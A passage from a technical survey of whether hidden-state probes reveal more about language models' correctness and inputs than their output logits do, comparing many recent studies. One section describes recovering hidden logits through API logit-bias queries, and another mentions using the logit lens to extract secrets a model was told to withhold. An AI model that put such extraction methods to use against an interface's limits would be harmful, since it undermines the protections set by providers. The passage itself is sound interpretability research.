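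The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers count as no signal. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, or about 0.01 and 0.07 nats by the same bell-curve estimate. More than four fifths of the probe's small signal on these shorter paths therefore lies beyond the margin, so the result for logic doesn't hold for every task, even with the same model and the same two answer words.

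### Correct answers among the likely tokens

A model's logits can reveal more than its reply even on open questions, which have far more than two possible answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted how often a token that matched the correct answer was among the k tokens with the highest logits, without using a probe. The prompt allowed the models to reply "unsure". On questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B answered 9.8% correctly. A matching token was in the top 5 for 48.3% of the questions and in the top 100 for 90.5%. The top-k logits did better than the replies, and logits are part of the output, so this information is in the output by definition.

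The counts are probably too high. A token matches if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, and a list of 100 tokens has many chances to match by accident. Qwen2-1.5B answered only 1.2% of the same questions correctly, yet it had a match in the top 100 for 75.3%. LLaMA3-8B's match rate was almost as high for the least popular entities (87.1%) as for the most popular. Counting how often the tokens match wrong answers of the same type would show how many matches are accidental.

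Tao and colleagues found firmer evidence in another experiment. They removed tokens that begin "unsure" and other uninformative ones, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue. Accuracy on the popular entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. In some models, then, "unsure" displaces correct answers much as YES displaces NO in Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses, since the model can no longer abstain.

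### Comparing numbers

Probes can be far more accurate than a model's output when the only output baseline is the reply. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly. Linear probes, each trained on 8,000 pairs, identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

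Yuchi and colleagues did not compare the probes with the logits, but their error analysis suggests that the logits might have done well. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always chose the second number, which was the right answer in the prompt's only example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama-2-7B switched to choosing the first. A constant preference for one position is an offset that can hide a good ranking. Adding examples improved every model, with little further gain after about five, but the smaller models stayed near chance when the two numbers were very close.

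To test this explanation, we could compute the log-probability of each number as the reply, subtract one from the other, and see how well the difference predicts which number is larger. If it did nearly as well as the probe, the models would be miscalibrated. We would also need to use the same prompt for the probe and the reply. In the experiment, the models saw a worked example before they replied, but the hidden states for the probe came from prompts without one.

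Fine-tuning on the same task raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding the probe's loss to the training objective raised it to 94.8%. Training can therefore teach the models to give these answers, but it also changes their hidden states, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the original logits already contained the answer.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, also compare a probe with the model's choice. They train one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose, both from the same hidden state. On benchmarks where the model often fails to choose the option the first probe predicts, the two probes rely on noticeably different directions. This could be concealment, but the chosen option does not show how close the other options came to being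 chosen.

### How far do the results conflict?

The studies measured their leads against different views of the output, which explains much of the apparent conflict between a lead of 40% on facts and one of 0.008 on logic.

| Study | Task | Output view beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Rank many answers to a factual question | Probability of the answer, with and without a length adjustment; P(True) |
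| Orgad and colleagues | Choose among 30 sampled answers | Emitted text: greedy, random and majority choice |
| Tao and colleagues | Find a factual answer, without a probe | Emitted answer, beaten by the top-k logits |
| Yuchi and colleagues | Compare two numbers | Emitted number |
| Park and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions | Chosen option |
| Villuri and colleagues | Check a conclusion or a position | Emitted answer by a wide margin; the YES/NO margin by 0.008 to 0.118 in AUC |

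A probe can outperform the model's emitted text even if the logits contain everything the probe finds. The real conflict is between Gekhman and colleagues and Villuri and colleagues, who both compared probes with scores from the logits.

A threshold offset can't explain the gap on factual questions, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change any ranking, and so doesn't change K or an AUC. The 40% should be compared with the probe's lead over the margin, not with the repair from 50% to 81%. On the logic questions, the probe's AUC is 9% higher than the margin's for the 0.6B model and 1% higher for the 8B model. On factual questions, the probe's lead is 14% to 57% for models about the size of the 8B model.

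The number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the difference either. P(True), the best output score in every setting, depends only on the difference between the logits of "A" and "B", so it is a two-way margin computed separately for each proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a probe on hidden states from the prompt that asks for "A" or "B", and it did about as well as their main probe. So even within a yes/no format, a probe can extract much more information about facts than the margin contains.

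The difficulty of the task may explain more. The larger models were right on over 90% of the logic questions when restricted to YES or NO, and a margin with an AUC of 0.98 leaves a probe little room to do better. On the factual questions, greedy decoding was right only 21% of the time. The short mazes are also difficult for the 0.6B model, and there the probe's AUC is 20% higher than the margin's, which is within the range for factual questions. One small model on one artificial task is weak evidence for this explanation, but making the logic questions harder for the larger models could test it.

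The studies agree more about layers. Both probe intermediate layers, and their results suggest that most of the information missing from the output survives to the last layer. Gekhman and colleagues found that K levels off in the final two thirds of the network and often drops slightly in the last layers. For Qwen3-0.6B, the AUC for logic reaches 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16 and stays there. Most of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from information that is still in the final state but is missing from one or two output scores. In principle the full list of logits would contain it too, but neither group trained a decoder on that list, so we don't know how much of the gap one would close.

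### When the competitor changes

With two fixed answers, one threshold can repair every question. Open questions have no such repair, because the right answer faces a different competitor each time. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, extend the margin to this case:

selection margin = logit of the right first token − highest logit of any other content token

Content tokens are those that contain a letter or a digit. The researchers used a trained probe, the logit lens and a form of the tuned lens to test whether the right token could be decoded from middle layers even when its final selection margin was negative. All three methods decoded the right token in a substantial fraction of the failures.

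The test at the end is harder than the test for decodability. The right token counts as decodable if it outscores a set of at most eight other answers to the same type of question, such as other birthplaces. It is selected at the end only if it outscores every other content token in the vocabulary. A token could therefore pass in the middle layers and fail at the end even if no information is lost in between. Applying the decodability test to the final logits would make the comparison fair.

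Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final state during failed runs, raising its component along the right token's readout direction to a level typical of the model's correct answers. In most of the models, this ranked the right token first in the majority of failures, which shows that many failures come from too little support for the right token in the final state. Even when the first token was right, most of the full answers were still wrong, because a name or title usually takes several tokens. The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so unlike the fitted YES/NO threshold, it can't be used to correct new replies.

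Common tokens tend to start with higher logits, so each word has its own offset. Removing the direction associated with frequency from the final state changed which tokens the models selected, but it rarely recovered the right answer. The gap on factual questions is therefore harder to repair than the one on yes/no questions. It is probably also harder to repair when a prompt assigns tasks to names and the right task is one of 25 candidates.

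### Recall or truth?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may draw on that association both when it correctly says that he worked there and when it wrongly says that he was born there.

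To separate such errors from plain guesses, the researchers blocked attention from the words that name the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 were associated. The researchers then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers, using either a probe on the last layer or the probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the AUCs.

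| Model | Kind of error | Answer probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Associated | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Unassociated | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Associated | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The probe's lead over the answer probability is largest for associated errors, where that probability is useless. For LLaMA-3-8B, nearly all of the probe's signal about these errors lies beyond the answer probability, but the signal is small. By the bell-curve estimate, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to about 0.06 nats, out of the 0.69 nats needed to tell right from wrong with certainty.

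The associated errors are hard to detect by design, because the labelling selects wrong answers that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Any signal of recall will therefore fail to separate them from correct answers. The probe still has some success on them, so the last layer must contain a little more than recall. Its failures on them also show that much of its success on ordinary errors comes from recognising guesses.

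The objection applies less directly to K, which compares answers to the same question. A probe can't raise K just by detecting that the model has learned about the subject, because the subject is the same for every answer. It could still raise K by detecting which answer is most strongly associated with the subject, since that answer is often correct. In the Volvo example, the probe ranks BMW fifth of six even though the model strongly favours BMW in its replies, but one example proves little. Cheang and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for the two kinds of error. The same could be done for K by counting only the pairs in which the incorrect answer is strongly associated with the subject, as Chicago is with Obama.

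## Do hidden states predict a model's mistakes better than its own confidence?

People who ask a model a question often don't know the right answer, so it is useful to predict whether the model's reply is wrong. A probe can be trained to do this, but the model's output can also help predict mistakes, because it shows how confident the model is.

### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to each token in its answer, summarized as the average log probability or the lowest probability. This measure depends on wording as well as correctness, since a model that could phrase the right answer in ten ways gives each phrasing a low probability.

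Entropy uses the whole next-token distribution, so it can differ between cases where the chosen token has the same probability. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each instead, the entropy is 2.65 nats.

Measuring agreement requires sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many match. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning, so that rewordings count as agreement. This measure takes several runs of the model, so it uses computation that the hidden states of a single run don't include.

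The fourth measure is P(True), the score used for the factual questions above. The model judges a proposed answer, and we read the probability of its verdict.

A model that has firmly learned a false fact will repeat it with high probability, low entropy and full agreement, so the first three measures all miss such errors. These measures are also fixed formulas, whereas a probe is trained on labelled examples, so a probe may outperform them because of that training rather than because it uses hidden states.

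### Training a classifier on the output

In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (AAAI 2026), Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues trained a classifier on the output too. Its input, which they call the LLM Output Signature, is the probability of every token in the answer and the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step. In practice, they sort each distribution, keep the 1,000 highest probabilities, and add the rank of the token the model wrote. Sorting discards the identities of the alternative tokens. The classifier, LOS-Net, is a small transformer with about a million parameters that uses the resulting sequence to predict whether the answer is correct.

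The tests covered trivia questions that need several facts (HotpotQA), judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB), and questions about film roles (Movies). The table gives AUCs, and its first column of scores shows the best of eight untrained measures, including P(True) and semantic entropy.

| Model and task | Best untrained measure | LOS-Net | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
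| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On average the probe beats the best untrained measure by 0.09, and LOS-Net beats the probe by 0.01. The probe's lead over the usual confidence scores is therefore weak evidence that the output lacks information the probe uses. The clearest example is the film reviews, where classifiers trained only on the probabilities and ranks of the written tokens reached 0.85 to 0.91, while simple averages, minimums and maximums of the token scores reached at most 0.57 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

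LOS-Net is a more flexible decoder than a typical probe and uses the whole answer, so its wins over probes don't show that the output contains more information than the hidden states. Its one clear loss, by 0.044 on HotpotQA with Llama, may be due to information that the output lacks or that the sorting discarded. LOS-Net doesn't need much of the distribution. With only the ten highest probabilities at each step, fewer than the twenty that some commercial interfaces provide, its AUC for Mistral on HotpotQA was 0.718, compared with 0.729 with the full thousand.

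A baseline's decoder matters just as much when the baseline is plain text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 144,000 long traces working through hard mathematics problems. For both models, a probe on the hidden states along the trace reached an AUC of 0.81 in predicting whether the final answer was correct. The text baseline used eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks and where the final answer appears. Boosted decision trees on these features reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

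The researchers had decided in advance not to count a lead below 0.05 as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states, so the probe failed their test at both sizes. If they had fitted a logistic regression to the same eleven features, the baseline would have scored 0.755 and 0.738, and the probe would have passed at both sizes. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness that these features miss. But none of the eleven features is a token probability, and the logits may well contain that information too.

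### Certain of what?

A confidence measure can also do worse than a probe because it measures something other than the property being predicted. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one. They rewrote every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, and asked four models whether the answer was medically correct. The property being predicted is therefore the correctness of an answer the model was given. The linear probes used the hidden state at the end of the question. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four styles.

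| Model | Entropy | Agreement | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The probe beats entropy by as much as 0.31, but entropy is a weak baseline here because it is low whether the model is certain the supplied answer is right or certain it is wrong. Agreement among samples has the same defect. P(True), which comes from the same two logits as the YES/NO margin, does distinguish the two cases. The probe beats P(True) by about 0.05 and 0.04 for the two smaller models and by 0.01 or not at all for the two larger ones. Even these leads are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the probe's best layer on the test questions.

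Mishra and colleagues argue that the probe still has a practical advantage on the larger models because it needs only one pass over the prompt and no written answer. That doesn't seem to be an advantage over P(True), whose logits come from the same pass. The probe also needs labelled examples, and its AUC fell by 0.21 on average when the researchers moved it to a different medical exam without retraining. P(True) isn't trained on the first exam, so it has no training that could fail to carry over, although its AUC may also vary between exams.

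On computer code, a model's confidence also predicts mistakes about as well as probes do. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models. These models start from a row of blanks and fill in or revise many positions over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. The models attempted each programming problem several times, and the researchers compared only passing and failing attempts at the same problem. The probe scored each program by how far its average hidden state lay along the direction from failing programs to passing ones.

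In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.842, and the entropy of the program's tokens had an AUC of 0.838. A third score, the probability the model gives to the program when all its tokens are blanked out, had 0.798. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model for code, the probe had 0.677 and token probability had 0.703. The DiffuCoder figures come from 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the researchers again reported the layer that did best on the test attempts, so a lead of 0.004 is too small to show that the probe is better.

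The diffusion models LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder would be better places than DiffuCoder to look for a signal beyond the output, but the comparison with confidence did not include them. The probe's AUC drops from 0.80 at its best layer to 0.68 at the last layer in LLaDA-flash, and from 0.73 to 0.61 in Stable-DiffCoder, but only from 0.842 to 0.838 in DiffuCoder. If the last layers discard the information, confidence scores should predict mistakes less well in the first two models.

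### Which failures a probe misses

An AUC does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. The mathematics study sorted them by having the model continue failed traces from many points, usually eight or sixteen times from each. A trace counts as recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from some later point, reach the correct answer. Some failed traces were never recoverable, some became unrecoverable partway, and some were recoverable to the end, so another attempt might well have succeeded.

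The probe misses a failure when it gives a wrong trace a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Never recoverable | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable to the end | 49% | 47% |

These rates are high for a probe with an AUC of 0.81 because most traces are correct, so a well-calibrated probe gives most traces a probability of being correct above one half. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. The difference between the rows remains after controlling for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. With these controls, a failure lost partway is 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than a recoverable one in the 8B model, and 3.7 points more likely in the 4B model.

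The probe does worst on the failures that a retry is least likely to fix. Agreement among samples may well have the same weakness, at least when the retries keep producing the same wrong answer. The study didn't measure which failures its text baseline misses, so we can't say whether the hidden states or the output would better predict failures that persist across retries.

The weakness lies partly in how the researchers trained the probe. In the 8B model, it gave a trace that was lost partway a higher score than a recoverable one 76% of the time. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained on the success rates of the continuations, did so only 40% of the time. (The two probes differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the whole cause.)

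How accurately the never-recoverable problems could be told from those lost partway also depended on the decoder. In the 8B model, a classifier on hidden states had an AUC of 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline that didn't use hidden states. The same classifier reached 0.721 on the features of transcoders, which convert the vectors inside the same layers into a much longer list of mostly inactive features. The transcoders compute those features from the network's own vectors, so they only make existing information about the failure easier to extract.

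### Hard questions and bad attempts

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. His probe read hidden states from three layers on all four passes, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On his harder set of logic questions, predicting mistakes from the hidden states alone gave an AUC of 0.683. Token probabilities combined with six facts about the question gave 0.681, and combining all of these with the hidden states gave 0.734.

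The interval for that gain includes zero, but this result depends on how the questions are divided for cross-validation, which Kirin's software doesn't specify. Across 31 equally legitimate divisions, the interval excluded zero in 16. The baseline is also unrealistically strong, because one of its six facts is which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The baseline did so 52% of the time, and only its token probabilities could distinguish the answers, since the facts about the question are the same for both.

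The two results don't conflict, because they rest on almost entirely different pairs. The test set has 59 wrong answers and 676 right ones, which makes 39,884 wrong-right pairs. Only 73 of those pairs, or 0.2%, share a question. Going from guessing to perfect ordering on these 73 pairs would raise the overall AUC by less than 0.001. The overall figure mostly measures how well a predictor identifies questions the model tends to fail, which is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person or a stronger model. The figure within questions measures how well it separates wrong answers from right ones on the same question, which is what we need for choosing among answers or stopping one early.

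A failure predictor's AUC can be much higher overall than among attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined several collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks by AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools. In one collection, a predictor that knew only how often the agent failed its other attempts at a task had an AUC of 0.945 overall and, by construction, exactly 0.5 within a task.

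One study trained hidden-state probes on two agents that had each tried 500 software repairs ten times. The probes read the state after one, three, five and ten turns. Within a task, their average AUC was close to chance, at 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other. The probes predicted other properties well, such as which software project the agent was working on. For the second agent, three simple measures of the run's length so far had a higher overall AUC than the best probe at every checkpoint, by 0.029 to 0.093, but were also at chance within a task. The study could have detected a within-task AUC of about 0.554 for this agent, so a weaker signal may exist.

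The study didn't compare the probes with the agents' token probabilities, but the hidden states held so little signal that there is hardly any advantage to explain. A weak signal would also be of little use. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped one agent only when the monitor's within-task AUC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Knowing which tasks were easy helped far more. With two million tokens, the other agent solved 167 tasks when it took them in order of estimated ease and token use, and 53 when it took them in turn.

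Kirin's 74% may depend on a peculiarity of his task. In 78% of the pairs from all his harder questions, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on 52% of the rest. It seems to detect, within 48 tokens, that an attempt will reach its answer early. The same test gave 53% on school mathematics and 57% on a sister model, and both intervals include chance. On the logic questions, the signal goes beyond the token probabilities, but the word-only classifier showed that it doesn't go beyond the emitted text.

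### When the other samples are in

Kirin also tested whether the probe could help decide which answers to withhold. A later version, which read the reasoning up to the final answer line, did help. When the model withheld the 30% of answers that this probe scored lowest, 92.6% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 88.4% when answers were ranked by length and token probabilities.

The baseline for the early probe was tougher and included the length, token probability and entropy of each finished answer, the facts about the question, and the number of other samples that agreed. Adding the probe changed the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0005).

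The probe captures a little information that agreement between samples misses. Among 1,855 answers on which all the readable samples agreed, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated these from the right ones with an AUC of 0.69. This doesn't improve the average result, either because the rest of the baseline supplies the same information or because such errors are too rare. The probe's remaining advantage is speed, since it needs only 48 tokens of a single answer, while measuring agreement requires several complete answers.

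### Comparing scores and combining them

Most of these results compare two scores without combining them, so they don't show how much of the probe's signal lies beyond the output. In DiffuCoder, the AUCs are 0.842 and 0.838. If the probe and the entropy contain the same information, a predictor using both would also score about 0.84. If their errors are unrelated, and both scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class, the combined predictor would reach about 0.92. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe has the lower AUC, but under the same assumptions adding it would raise the AUC from 0.703 to about 0.76.

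In the table, "compared" means that the difference is the probe's AUC minus the baseline's. "Added" means that it is the gain from giving a predictor both the probe and the baseline, so the result conditions on the baseline. Of the studies in the table, only the mathematics study and Kirin's work add the probe to a baseline, and only Kirin's baselines include the model's confidence. The cybersecurity test by Li, Ma and Wang also added a probe to a baseline, using a fuller view of the output, and the gains were 0.002 to 0.060.

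| Property | Output baseline | Baseline AUC | Probe AUC | Difference | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct, average of three tasks and two models | Best untrained measure | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.09 | Compared |
| The same | LOS-Net | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 | Compared |
| Supplied medical answer is correct, Gemma-2-2B | P(True) | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 | Compared |
| The same, Llama-3-8B | P(True) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | Compared |
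| Program passes its tests, DiffuCoder-7B | Token entropy | 0.838 | 0.842 | +0.004 | Compared |
| The same, Qwen2.5-Coder | Token probability | 0.703 | 0.677 | −0.026 | Compared |
| Mathematics answer is correct, Qwen3-4B | Text features | 0.778 | 0.814 | +0.036 | Compared |
| The same, Qwen3-4B and 8B | Text features | 0.77–0.78 | 0.81 | +0.034 to +0.041 | Added |
| Logic answer is correct, across questions | Token probability and question facts | 0.681 | 0.683 | +0.053 | Added |
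| The same, within a question | Token probability | 0.52 | 0.74 | +0.22 | Compared |
| The same, within a question | Words of the first 48 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 | Compared |
| Agent's run succeeds, within a task | Length of the run so far | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 | Compared |

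## Which details of an input reach the logits?

Training pushes a model to output the right answer to a question, but not most other details of the input. When someone asks whether a picture contains a blue sphere, for example, the correct answer doesn't depend on whether the sphere is metal or on what is behind it. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple tested how much of this unrequested detail stays in the hidden states and how much reaches the logits.

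### The image test

The researchers gave three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told them to reply in one word. The main images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR collection, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The objects are small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. The researchers asked about all 15,600 objects, using the shortest description that picks out each one, such as "yellow sphere", and asked an equal number of questions about objects that weren't there.

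They also made copies of each scene with random speckle (Gaussian noise), glass blur or motion blur, at several strengths. As this noise gets stronger, the models answer "no" more often, even though the object is still there. The probes had to predict the type and strength of the noise, the properties of the object in question (the target), and the properties of the other objects, which should not affect the answer.

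The probes read hidden states and logits from the position where the model predicts its reply. All questions about an image and its noisy copies went into the same part of the data, so no probe saw a test scene during training. The first version of the study, from April 2026, used small neural networks as probes, while the October revision uses linear probes.

### From two logits to eighty

The table gives the accuracy of the neural probes for Qwen3-VL. "Yes/no variants" are about a dozen tokens such as "Yes" and "NO". The last two columns use one or two logits per layer, roughly 35 or 70 in total.

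| Property | Chance | Best hidden state | Two logits | Yes/no variants | One per layer | Two per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise type | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Target's shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Target's colour | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Target's size | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Target's material | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
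| Target's position (nine squares) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Background shapes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Background colours | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Background sizes | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Background materials | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Fedzechkina and colleagues call the hidden states an "oracle" that retains everything about the scene. That description fits the results for noise and most target properties, but the accuracy of 0.58 for background materials is not far above chance. The model may keep such details mainly at the image positions, which the probes didn't read.

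The two logits mostly reflect what changes the answer. The researchers scaled the error in predicting the noise's strength so that a baseline without any information scores 1.00. Predictions from the best hidden states had errors of 0.01 to 0.06. Predictions from the two logits had errors of 0.24 for Qwen3-VL, 0.39 for Llama and 0.75 for LLaVA, so the study's description, "high accuracy", fits only some of the models. The two logits contained almost no information about the target's colour or material, and no measurable information about the other objects' shapes and colours.

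Details of the target that appear only in the image do reach the logits. The question always names the target's shape, and 73% of the descriptions add exactly one adjective, so a probe that finds "yellow" in the logits may be detecting the word in the prompt rather than the colour in the image. The researchers therefore scored mentioned and unmentioned properties separately. Mentioned properties were easier to predict, but probes also predicted unmentioned ones above chance from the logits of the yes/no variants, and well from a set with half as many logits as the model has layers.

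### A wider view, a smaller share

We can get a rough idea of how much of the signal lies beyond each view by asking how much of the hidden state's lead over chance the view fails to match:

apparent share = (accuracy from hidden state − accuracy from view) / (accuracy from hidden state − chance)

| Property, Qwen3-VL | Two logits | Yes/no variants | One per layer | Two per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
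| Target's colour | 94% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Target's size | 77% | 54% | 33% | 28% |
| Target's material | 94% | 79% | 64% | 42% |
| Background shapes | 100% | 84% | 45% | 42% |
| Background colours | 100% | 84% | 26% | 21% |
| Background sizes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every column uses the same hidden states, so only the choice of output view can explain why the share for colour falls from 94% to zero. The share for material falls more slowly, and the share for background sizes does not fall. At two logits per layer, the apparent share for the target's material is also lower in the other models, at 25% for LLaVA and 31% for Llama.

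These percentages are based on accuracy, and no probe received both the hidden state and the logits, so they do not measure the share in the information-theoretic sense. Accuracy also tends to overstate how much information a weak view carries. If we roughly convert the colour accuracies to nats with Fano's inequality, the share beyond the yes/no variants is about 74% instead of 52%.

The April figures reverse when the neural probe is given still more logits. At fifteen per layer, or 500 to 600 in all, its accuracy for colour in Qwen3-VL drops to 0.12, exactly chance. The larger set includes all the logits in the smaller ones, so it can't contain less information about the colour. The probe failed to learn from the extra inputs, and the researchers suggest that a larger dataset might prevent some of this overfitting. In principle the gap should close completely at the full vocabulary, because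 all the logits together determine the final state, but the study uses far fewer.

Most of the detail missing from the two logits still seems to be present in the network's last layer, just before the readout. The best hidden state usually came from an intermediate layer, but the last layer did about as well.

### Two logits at every layer

Earlier researchers had used the logit lens and the tuned lens to extract secrets that a model had been told not to reveal. Fedzechkina and colleagues wanted to know whether someone without access to the hidden states could learn as much. They applied the tuned lens at every layer and kept only the scores for "yes" and "no". This trajectory has two numbers per layer, so they could compare it with an equally large set of final logits.

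| Model and source | Target's colour | Target's material | Background shapes | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, trajectory | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL, final logits | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| LLaVA, trajectory | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| LLaVA, final logits | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Llama, trajectory | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Llama, final logits | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

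Neither the final logits nor the trajectory is better overall. The logits are better for colour in all three models, perhaps because the vocabulary contains the names of colours, while the trajectory follows only two words. For the number of other objects, the better source depends on the model. The probes were not quite matched, since the trajectory probe was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring layers, and the logit probe was an ordinary network. Even so, the result suggests that withholding hidden states does little to protect details of the input if an interface publishes seventy well-chosen logits.

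### When an interface shows only twenty

Real interfaces return values for fewer tokens. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which some models may not support. In the image study's simulation of this limit, a linear probe's accuracy for colour in Qwen3-VL fell from 85% to at most 48%. Much of the colour information must therefore be in the exact values of lower-ranked logits.

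In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found the same in text. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the usual measure of difference between two distributions could fall to zero because it gives most weight to likely tokens, but the stored probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens.

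A limit of 20 is also weaker than it looks if users can adjust the logits. Morris and colleagues add a bias to one token and search for the smallest bias that makes it the model's top choice. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top logit, so users can recover any logit from the emitted text alone. Each token takes a few dozen queries at most, depending on the precision. OpenAI's page also lists a bias setting, from −100 to 100. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that repeated sampling could reveal the probabilities too, but this works only for fairly likely tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples.

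### Photographs

The researchers repeated the test on MSCOCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, adding noise to the whole photograph, to the object alone or to everything except the object. The surroundings affected the models' answers. In LLaVA, strong Gaussian noise over the whole photograph lowered the average probability of "yes" from 0.84 to 0.09, but the same noise on the object alone lowered it only to 0.35. The background is evidence about the answer because, for example, a chair is more likely to be present in a photograph of a table.

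Two logits per layer again gave lower errors than two logits alone, but higher errors than the best hidden state. For noise in the surroundings, Qwen3-VL's best hidden state gave an error of 0.14, compared with 0.78 for two logits and 0.49 for two logits per layer. For how prominent the object was, as rated by GPT-5 from the list of objects in the photograph, the errors were 0.38, 0.74 and 0.52. All these properties can affect the answer, and the photographs had no equivalent of a sphere's unmentioned material, so the evidence that irrelevant details leak comes only from the artificial scenes.

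### Why the details survive

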